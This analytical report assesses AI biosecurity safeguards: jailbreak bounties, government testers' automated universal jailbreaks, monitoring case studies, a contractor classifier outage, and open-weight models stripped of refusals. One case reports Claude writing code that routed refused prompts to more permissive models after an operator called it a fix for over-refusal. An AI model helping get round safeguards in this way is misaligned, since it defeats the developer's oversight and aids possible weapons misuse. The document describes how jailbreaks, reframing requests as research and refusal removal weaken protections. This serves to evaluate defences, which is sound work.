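The trial with 24 novices is better evidence than the rest on whether jailbreaks damage answers, because it measured what people did with the answers. In 2025 Anthropic said that most of the jailbreaks from its bounty and other testing produced badly degraded answers, although this varied. In February 2026 it said much the same about the jailbreaks it had learned of since, but added that it was relying on limited testing. Anthropic also said in its 2025 report that it is often unclear whether a loss of quality is small enough for a jailbreak to count as highly effective. There is decent support, then, for the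 claim that jailbreaks tend to damage answers. It would be a mistake to rely on this as a separate layer of protection, since a single jailbreak that left answers intact would remove it.

### Testing since release

Anthropic has continued to pay outsiders to attack the released system. It says its bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025. The testers sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. Anthropic pays a smaller amount for partial success, which encourages people to keep trying. It also runs a special bounty before making a large change to the classifiers. Bounty testers and other outside experts have kept finding jailbreaks.

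Government testers have been particularly good at getting past safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences. They also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

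That second achievement makes the hours figures a weaker measure of safety. Fifty hours of skilled work is a real obstacle, but if software can do much of the refining, an attacker needs less skilled labour, and anyone who obtains the software benefits from its makers' skill. However, the government testers had to build the system first, which few attackers could do.

Test results depend heavily on who does the testing. Writing about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz says that the UK institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and he doubts that the institute is anywhere near the limit of what is possible. Anthropic's plans, which he quotes, also suggest a weakness in finding jailbreaks, since one goal is for the company's own team to become better at it than all the bounty participants together. If a hundred bounty hunters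 find nothing in a month, that is fairly good evidence that an amateur would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a team as capable as the UK institute's would.

A state might be able to assemble such a team, but a lone microbiologist could not. On this evidence, the safeguards are weak against people who are expert at attacking AI systems, but a scientist without that skill may get little further than a novice when the classifiers flag a question as dangerous.

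Scientists have an advantage over novices because they can ask questions that don't look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Partly for this reason, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but these safeguards blocked far more than those tested in its 2025 public challenge. Broader blocking leaves attackers fewer innocent-looking topics to use as cover, but it also shuts out many honest biologists. The result therefore can't show how well a narrower classifier would protect a more capable model.

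Results from different companies are also hard to compare. In a discussion of cybersecurity, Anthropic notes that there is no agreed scale for jailbreak severity. One company may count a method that unlocks a few bad answers as a jailbreak, while another counts only methods that unlock most of a domain. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra cover only refusal training, while the task in Anthropic's bounty is to beat the classifiers, so a success in one can't be compared with a success in the other.

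### Anthropic's forecast and what happened

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. By February 2026, the company knew of none.

"Public" here covers only jailbreaks that someone could readily find by searching the internet for a term such as "jailbreak", so one that circulated in a closed chat group wouldn't count. The firms Anthropic hires to watch such groups hadn't found any universal jailbreaks there, but the company admits that the firms may not have got into the right groups.

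The narrow meaning is the right one for ordinary novices, since most of them would use a search engine to look for a jailbreak. This is probably the most encouraging result in the record. The company was reporting on itself, but a widely shared jailbreak would be hard to hide, and many people would gladly announce one.

The record on private jailbreaks was worse. By February Anthropic had fixed all the ones it knew about except the most recent, but the repairs had taken longer than it hoped. Its earlier experiments had suggested that repairs could be fast. In 2025 Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the attacks in Sharma and colleagues' study and split them by date. It used a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking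 it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

After this quick retraining, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could reduce this by adding more harmless biology to the training data. It also warned that some attacks would expose deeper weaknesses, which could take weeks or months to fix because they required new kinds of defence.

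Slow repairs matter little to a novice who depends on public jailbreaks and can't find one, but someone who has discovered their own jailbreak or bought one can use it until Anthropic learns of the weakness and fixes it. Many of the known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a repair aimed at one may also close others that Anthropic has never seen, and a slow repair leaves them all open longer. The difference between the public and private records is some of the stronger evidence that the safeguards work better against people who aren't skilled at evading them.

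The forecast also left out the eleven-month gap in the contractors' classifiers, which The Next Web reported covered about 50,000 people. Anthropic had said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, as happened here, it would treat this as similar to having a universal jailbreak available, and worse. It expected such events to be rare. The gap was still open when Anthropic wrote its February assessment, which hadn't considered those contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Ordinary members of the public couldn't use the gap, so it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it shows that few jailbreaks may be known even while the safeguards are off somewhere else.

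### The dispute over 10 to 40 hours

Some critics think the safeguards in these tests took too few hours to break for the delay to matter. In an online debate about Anthropic's protections, one critic estimated that roughly ten hours of effort was enough to jailbreak basically any model. A biological weapon takes vastly longer to make, so in this view the safeguards are a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about making one.

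Others replied that the example behind the estimate involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's stricter protections didn't cover at the time. The testers who produced the example accepted this, but said they had later got past the biological filters too, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours. They said Anthropic fixed the weakness after they reported it. Their 40 hours is close to the 50-hour average from the public challenge, although the classifiers and questions were different.

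Even 40 hours adds little to a long project. Someone working full time for twelve weeks puts in about 480 hours, so 10 more hours would add about 2%, 40 hours about 8%, and 50 hours about 10%. If the added time were the only obstacle, the critics would be right that a committed attacker would spend the extra hours.

But these figures are for skilled attackers. An attack that takes a skilled tester 40 hours might take 400 hours for a microbiologist who has never attacked a language model, or the microbiologist might never succeed. The public challenge suggests as much, since nearly everyone who passed the first question failed to finish. The critics' argument is strongest for attackers who already know how to evade safeguards or can hire someone who does.

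Defenders of the safeguards also pointed out that an attacker has to send many failed prompts while searching for a jailbreak, which makes the attacker easier to catch. Most published figures for the hours a jailbreak takes don't account for this. Bounty hunters work through access that Anthropic provides, so they don't lose their accounts when their attempts fail, whereas a real attacker might have to keep starting again. How much this slows an attacker depends on whether anyone acts on the warning signs. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had given less priority to offline monitoring, its system for spotting jailbreaks after the fact, because the results hadn't been actionable enough. That weakens the defenders' argument but doesn't refute it, because a developer can have other ways to notice a suspicious account.

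Another reply to the critics was that answers obtained by tricking a model may be unreliable. A person seeking one dangerous answer may get half a dozen that contradict each other, with no way to tell which is right. This is a serious problem for novices, and the poor judgement of the most confident participants in Zhang's trial suggests that many wouldn't notice it. Experts can more easily spot the bad answers, so this reply is less reassuring about the people the critics had in mind, who are serious about the project and may be trained for it.

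Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many questions, because it expects attackers to need sustained help. One defender of the classifiers conceded that a team with skilled jailbreakers doesn't need a universal method, because it can work on just the few questions holding it up and do the same again when it gets stuck. Nobody in the debate produced a good measurement of how long that takes against the newer biological classifiers.

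Anthropic's bounties give a rough idea of what the skill costs. In 2025 it offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. At the later maximum of $45,000, the same work pays $900 an hour. An attacker buying a jailbreak might have to beat that price and find a seller willing to break the law, so a lone graduate would struggle, while a team with millions of dollars could easily afford it. Anthropic recognises that its bounty becomes less effective if universal jailbreaks are worth more to someone else, and it watches for signs of a market in them.

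Even a bought jailbreak works only until someone else reports the weakness and Anthropic fixes it. A team that needed answers for only a week could accept that risk, but one that needed help for three months might have to buy or build several jailbreaks in turn, unless Anthropic was slow to fix the weaknesses.

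## What have account monitoring and user checks caught and missed?

Account monitoring should be better than classifiers at noticing experts, whose individual questions often look like ordinary research. A classifier judges one exchange at a time and has to decide within moments whether to block it. A reviewer can take longer, read a question alongside the hundred before it, and check information outside the text, such as where the user connects from and which other accounts share that connection. In 2026 Anthropic found several groups of working scientists who were using its models covertly, but one group returned within days of losing its accounts.

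### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one investigation from beginning to end. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, altering it to give it a new or stronger property. The classifier seemed to have blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff investigated further because they were worried that the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

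Anthropic staff found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent their traffic through computers in the United States and used a zero-data-retention service, in which the provider doesn't store conversations. According to Anthropic, the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform too. Staff may have been able to read it only because it took a different route.

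Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and passed its findings to government authorities and the other AI companies involved. The operator regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

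Another case in the same report shows more clearly what a whole account can reveal. A procurement manager in Moscow, buying goods with both civilian and military uses, asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic describes these requests as "individually mundane", and a classifier checking only a request for a quote would have had no reason to block it. But the same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

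Most bans have nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons between July and December 2025. That is about 7,900 a day, so software must do most of the sorting, and investigations like the one above can cover only a tiny fraction of accounts.

Anthropic routinely reports child sexual exploitation to the US centre that collects such reports, and sent it 15,079 in the first half of 2026. In its threat report, by contrast, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

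OpenAI can also restrict users without banning them. GPT-6 Astra refuses more dual-use questions from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A scientist flagged by mistake loses some help but keeps the account, and a hostile user may take longer to realise that anyone is watching. The restriction does little to stop someone who opens a second account.

### Five cases involving scientists

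The chikungunya platform was the first of five biological cases that Anthropic made public in September. As far as Anthropic knows, no other private company had published evidence of possible misuse of its own AI platform for biological weapons. The users in all five cases appeared to be trained scientists. They had got around Anthropic's regional blocks, and Anthropic says they tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

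| Subject of the work | Who the users appeared to be | Effect of the classifiers | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists with civilian and military links, using a covert platform | Blocked the requests that started the investigation | Bans in May 2026, then more bans after the operator returned |
| Avian influenza | A researcher with credible institutional links | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Ban |
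| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer of a reseller, applying for a grant at a state-associated laboratory | Let the work through | Ban |
| Venom peptides | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let nearly all of it through | Ban in May 2026 for evading regional blocks |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national public programme | Let nearly all of it through | Ban in May 2026 for evading regional blocks |

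The chikungunya case is the only one in which Anthropic says what first drew its attention. In the others, it says that it discovered or surfaced an account and describes what it found there. So it isn't clear how much automated flags, staff searches or luck contributed to those discoveries.

The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using a privacy-focused email service and a rented server in the US. The researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, in a group that probably had physical samples of the virus. Classifiers on stronger models block this kind of research, so all the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis.

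An earlier trial gives a rough idea of how much the researcher lost by using a weaker model. People with two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% with only the internet, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with the stronger Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An influenza specialist would need different help than the trial's participants did, so the gap between the models may not be the same.

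The orthopoxvirus case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the applicant wanted to study how to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same understanding could help someone who wanted to strengthen one.

The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together sent tens of thousands of messages within days. This undermines account monitoring's basic assumption that one account's history is one person's history. If a dozen people share an account, a reviewer may mistake several harmless projects for one alarming project, or miss one person's questions among everyone else's. Banning the account removes all the customers at once, but they can move together to the reseller's next account.

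In the last two cases the classifiers barely interfered, which Anthropic says was by design. It built them to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic says it also aimed the safeguards on its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly at novices, because tests had shown that those models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

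### Why Anthropic could not judge intent

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The venom researcher wanted to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection also covered toxins that cause paralysis, some related to export-controlled substances. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of certain agents vague in official progress reports. That secrecy would help conceal a weapons programme, but a scientist might also want it to protect unpublished results or because a funder insists on confidentiality.

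Even a user's full and honest account of their work might not reveal a weapons programme, because scientists don't always know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Someone who read everything such a researcher typed would find a sincere belief that the project was peaceful. Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious intent tend to be unsophisticated. If so, monitoring that looks for stated intent will mainly find novices.

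Honest scientists also greatly outnumber hostile ones. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Suppose one of the 35 was part of a weapons programme, and a reviewer had a 90% chance of flagging it and a 10% chance of flagging each honest project. On average, the reviewer would flag 0.9 hostile projects and 3.4 honest ones, so about four in five flags would be mistakes. These error rates are invented, and real reviewers may do worse on research that even specialists find hard to classify.

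Anthropic therefore banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer service, a violation it could establish without knowing what they intended. A scientist doing the same work under their own name in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

### Did the experts get through, or did Anthropic catch them?

Experts probably got past the safeguards. Classifiers let three of the five projects proceed, and one researcher got a complete grant application from a strong model before losing access. The first group's chikungunya research continued after the bans, and Claude still helped edit its results. These researchers needed little or no skill at jailbreaking. They mainly needed a reseller and a topic the classifiers didn't screen for.

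But Anthropic did find them, and in three cases its content filters alone would not have stopped the work. An expert can disguise a question as ordinary research more easily than they can hide a connection through a server that a banned group has also used. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic found, among other traces, proxies shared with a banned account farm. In the influenza case, the classifiers also kept the researcher away from the models that could have helped most.

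The first reading fits the evidence better if safeguards are meant to deny help, because most of these users got help before they lost their accounts. Monitoring mainly limited how long they could continue, and only slightly in the chikungunya case. It also gave Anthropic and governments useful information about research they might not otherwise have known about.

The five cases can't show how much better the safeguards work against novices, because none involves a novice and Anthropic chose them as notable examples of misuse, not typical ones. Nobody outside the company knows how many beginners it banned for biology in the same months, or how many experts it missed. The cases may also give a distorted picture of experts. All five groups had evaded regional blocks and left traces unrelated to biology, while a microbiologist at a university in a supported country would leave fewer such traces.

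Critics can fairly complain that most outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and the details of agents and techniques, because publishing them could expose working scientists to harm. That is a decent reason, but it leaves independent virologists unable to say whether the projects were alarming or routine. Some governments and other AI companies received its findings on the chikungunya platform and could check those. Anthropic already wanted to keep more user data and give biologists access through trusted programmes, and it uses the cases to argue for both.

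Summaries of the cases can also sound more reassuring than the details. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company said it had blocked each malicious activity it identified, but the operator of the first platform had come back within days.

### The monitoring Anthropic gave up on

Investigators found these users by examining particular accounts and networks. Anthropic had also planned to search for jailbreaks more systematically, using software that scans conversations after they end. Such software can be slower and larger than a live classifier because no user is waiting for an answer. In 2025 the company hoped it would identify the jailbreaks people were using and measure how often new ones appeared.

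By February 2026, Anthropic had given this offline monitoring less priority because it wasn't actionable enough. Such a system might flag many conversations written by honest biologists, or find jailbreaks that engineers already knew about. The company published no figures, so it's hard to tell whether the idea failed or the staff had better things to work on. Anthropic continued to monitor customers exempt from the classifiers and to search for leaked access keys.

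The decision probably matters more for skilled attackers than for novices. A web search can find a public jailbreak, but unless a bounty hunter reports the same weakness, the best sign of a private jailbreak is a conversation where someone has used it.

Anthropic has since used an automated system to look for weaknesses. In October 2026 it said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that the system had attacked three generations of its biology classifiers, using the eight questions from its bounty programme. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Automated attacks may reduce the need to learn about jailbreaks from real attackers, but they can't show whether anyone is exploiting the weaknesses they find, which offline monitoring could.

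The company has also become more interested in monitoring users, though it hasn't said it reversed the February decision. According to its roadmap, it aims to build a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users and conversations with little or no human involvement. The first version will cover only some products and look for cyberattacks, with biology presumably coming later.

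The September cases help explain why Anthropic began a major project in spring 2026 to change how long it keeps data for certain future models. In its threat report, the company concludes that data retention is necessary for identifying misuse, along with information about accounts and institutions. A live classifier can still block a request if the conversation isn't stored, but nobody can review the conversation later.

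Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, mentions an expansion of offline monitoring. The expansion covers AI agents that Anthropic runs internally, not customers who might want help with a weapon.

### Eleven months without filters

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its classifiers didn't run on conversations between its models and the contractors who rate and test them. A software flag meant for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off monitoring, so the system didn't record suspicious conversations or send them for review. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

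Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning novices. It added that before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of them. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they could use their access for more than rating a fixed set of answers.

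A gap like this removes most of novices' usual disadvantages. With the classifiers off, a novice only has to get past the model's own refusals. Asking 60 questions is also no riskier than asking 5, because the system isn't recording warning signs.

The novice may even gain more from the gap than the expert does, since the classifiers had hindered the novice more. Scientific training would still help someone understand the answers and use them in a laboratory, but skill at evading the filters gives the expert no advantage while the gap lasts. The remaining barrier is getting hired, which had little to do with knowing biology.

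Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack the model to test it, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found a handful with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic considered the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

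This is fairly reassuring about novices, but less so about experts. Novices would have had little reason to disguise their questions, and a model should detect their blunt requests. But a model that screens users' text for harmful content could easily miss a trained biologist's ordinary-looking question.

The test conversations are another weak point. Anthropic said that a job testing the model's safeguards would have given a hostile person the access they needed, and that person's questions would have looked like part of the work. If the 30 conversations staff read came from the 378 flagged test conversations, they read about 8%. If five of the 378 had been hostile, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time.

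Anthropic's regular classifier tests could have missed this problem. In February 2026, the company described sending identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere. A test prompt without the internal-use flag would presumably have reached a working classifier each time, even while the contractors' conversations went unfiltered.

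The company now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect many conversations before anyone notices.

A second failure on the same contractor platforms supports that worry. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biology classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, but The Next Web reported that the company was acting on an outside tip. Anthropic disclosed both failures in a risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers, can request an external review of the report but had not done so when the company published it.

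## How much do open-weight models and existing expertise weaken the safeguards?

A developer's classifiers and account monitoring only work on conversations that pass through computers the developer controls, so they don't cover an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine or a rented server. Even if the developer publishes a classifier with the model, the user can leave it off.

The developer also can't correct its mistakes. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak or suspend a model for every customer at once, but nobody can do either with a model that people have already copied. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore calls the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model persistent and irreversible, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

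Open-weight models come with refusal training, but it is stored in the weights, which users can change. AISI says this training is often easy to reverse. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

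Two models is a very small sample. A model can also comply with a request and still get the answer wrong, and removing refusals can damage a model's performance. Someone using an altered model may therefore get unreliable answers, as with a poor jailbreak.

Even so, an altered open-weight model removes most of what holds novices back, much as the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters did. Experts gain less because the safeguards hindered them less to begin with.

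### How far behind are open-weight models?

The main remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. If a closed model refuses to help a novice, the novice may only have to wait until an open model is as capable.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, using scores from an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the leading model, rather than statistically close to it.

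Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some private tests may overstate the gap, because they use outside hosting companies that may run the open models badly.

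The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap of about six months in its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap may not have widened again.

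AISI warns that its results can't support conclusions about other capabilities, and none of these figures measures biology separately. The lag in biology could be shorter, because knowledge from published papers may be easier to train into a model than skill at long hacking tasks. It could be longer if open-weight developers have put most of their effort into coding.

The current abilities of open models may matter more than how far behind they are. Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stricter weapons protections, scores about 143 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. So anyone can now download a model with more general ability than the one those protections first covered. That doesn't prove Kimi K2.6 would help as much with a weapon, because the index isn't a test of biology.

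### What open-weight models know about biology

Open-weight models do worryingly well on tests of biological knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the American company's first open-weight model, compares Beam with 12 other open models. One test covers practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert, even though each expert answered questions chosen to suit their own specialism. All 13 models scored higher than that, from 48.3% to 61%.

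These were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right statements might still be little help to someone whose experiment has failed. The comparison also leaves out closed models, so it doesn't show how far behind them the open ones are.

Most of these models would also answer dangerous questions without being modified. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse from an ordinary user. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. The graders counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was wrong or incomplete, so the figures reflect how often the models answered more than how useful the answers were.

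CAISI got a similar result for GLM-5.2, which answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate or test versions of the model with refusals removed. It therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

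An experiment with novices is more encouraging. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with no other sources allowed. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

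That is too strong for a study of this size. It had no group working without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. The participants also had less scientific education than the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined points. With one high score among ten people, the true rate of high scores could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The median can be zero even if a model helps a few novices a great deal. The Kimi group averaged 6.6, against 0.4 for the Beam group. Beam's more frequent refusals may explain part of the difference, and an altered copy of Beam wouldn't have them.

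Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds little to what comparable open models already provide. Anthropic compares its models with a world that has no AI better than 2023's. The same model could therefore cross Anthropic's novice threshold and still get Reflection AI's lowest level of concern. Comparing a new release with the last open model is reasonable, but if every developer does this, the help available to novices can grow a lot without any single release counting as a material increase.

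### Who can run an altered model?

Anyone who wants to run a private, unguarded model has to find or make an altered version and set it up on powerful hardware that they rent or own. Beam has 501 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, far too many for a home computer.

This takes computing skill and money, which a biology degree doesn't provide. A career microbiologist may be no better at it than a recent chemistry graduate. The technical work favours experts mainly because they are more likely to have funds and colleagues with the computing skill.

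However, only one person has to remove a model's safeguards for others to use the result, and altered models already circulate on the same public sites as the originals. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that someone could also host a stripped version of a leading open model in a permissive country and open it to anyone with an account. A novice could then use it as easily as an ordinary chatbot. This would be like a public universal jailbreak that the original developer could never fix.

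A hosted service is risky for an attacker because the host can read what users type, the police can seize its servers, and the attacker can't be sure who runs it. Running a model at home avoids these problems, and smaller models make that more practical. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best AI within a year or less. If that still holds, a novice who can install software could privately run a model about as capable as the best of late 2025.

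Sometimes a novice wouldn't need an altered model. In the *Guardrails Under Test* pilot, changing only the stated reason for a request, from a harmful purpose to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Most of the 27 models were open-weight, and pretending to be a researcher takes very little skill at evading safeguards.

The safeguards on a closed model still restrict access to capabilities that open models lack. For a novice, these are the capabilities the closed model has beyond those of the best unguarded model they can get. The developer still has an advantage over novices who try to misuse its newest models, but that advantage matters less with each advance in open models.

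### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers of open-weight models can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes much less. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text on dual-use biology. The models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), meant to restore the missing knowledge.

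Filtering training data is also harder to undo than later safety training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing. Developers of specialised biological models have already adopted it. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. It was still unclear whether the good results from language models would carry over to models like these.

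A filtered model can still use information that the user supplies. *Deep Ignorance* found that its models could use the missing knowledge when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An expert who knows which papers matter could provide them, while a novice might not know what was missing. Filtering may therefore still offer some protection against novices, even after someone has altered and shared the model. A search tool that finds the right papers by itself would weaken that protection.

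The method also depends on how much each developer removes and how many developers use it, because a novice can choose a model whose developer didn't filter out biology. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of gpt-oss-120b, yet that model was among the 13 that beat the expert score on pathogens. Reflection AI says it filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, and that filters aimed at particular harms will come later.

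### Stolen and copied models

An attacker who stole a closed model's weights would have the best available model without its classifiers, and wouldn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. But a state or well-funded group able to steal from a leading AI company probably has scientists of its own. The security standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state attackers.

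Novices would benefit from a stolen model only if the thief shared it, but files can spread quickly. In March 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers access. Someone with access leaked the model, so the incident is weak evidence of how hard a break-in would be.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. All three companies publish open-weight models.

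The closed model's safeguards don't transfer to the copy, but they can limit what gets copied, because answers blocked by a classifier can't be used as training data. Anthropic said the campaigns had mainly targeted coding, reasoning and using software tools. Any help with biological weapons would therefore come mostly from the copy's better general reasoning, combined with biology it had learned elsewhere.

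Copying may also work less well for the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If this hypothesis is right, distillation could help open models catch up on what novices need sooner than on what experts need.

### What trained people have done without AI

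Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members when it tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. The leader of its biological work had done graduate research in virology, and its leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The group tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but caused no known deaths. The anthrax it released was a harmless strain.

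Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme did far more damage than its biological one. The group's attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Danzig and colleagues (2011), who interviewed imprisoned members for their study *Aum Shinrikyo*, judged the biological programme a failure and the chemical one more capable than the subway attack suggested. They stress that biological production depends heavily on practical skill that people don't get from reading.

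The anthrax letters of 2001 show what a more skilled person could do. Someone mailed the bacteria to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for years at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

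Not everyone accepts that conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the bacteria had come from. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material unnoticed, and the FBI had earlier pursued another scientist whom the government later cleared. If the FBI was right about Ivins, one specialist with a good laboratory needed no AI. Even if someone else was responsible, the attack very probably took specialist skill or access to a specialist's material.

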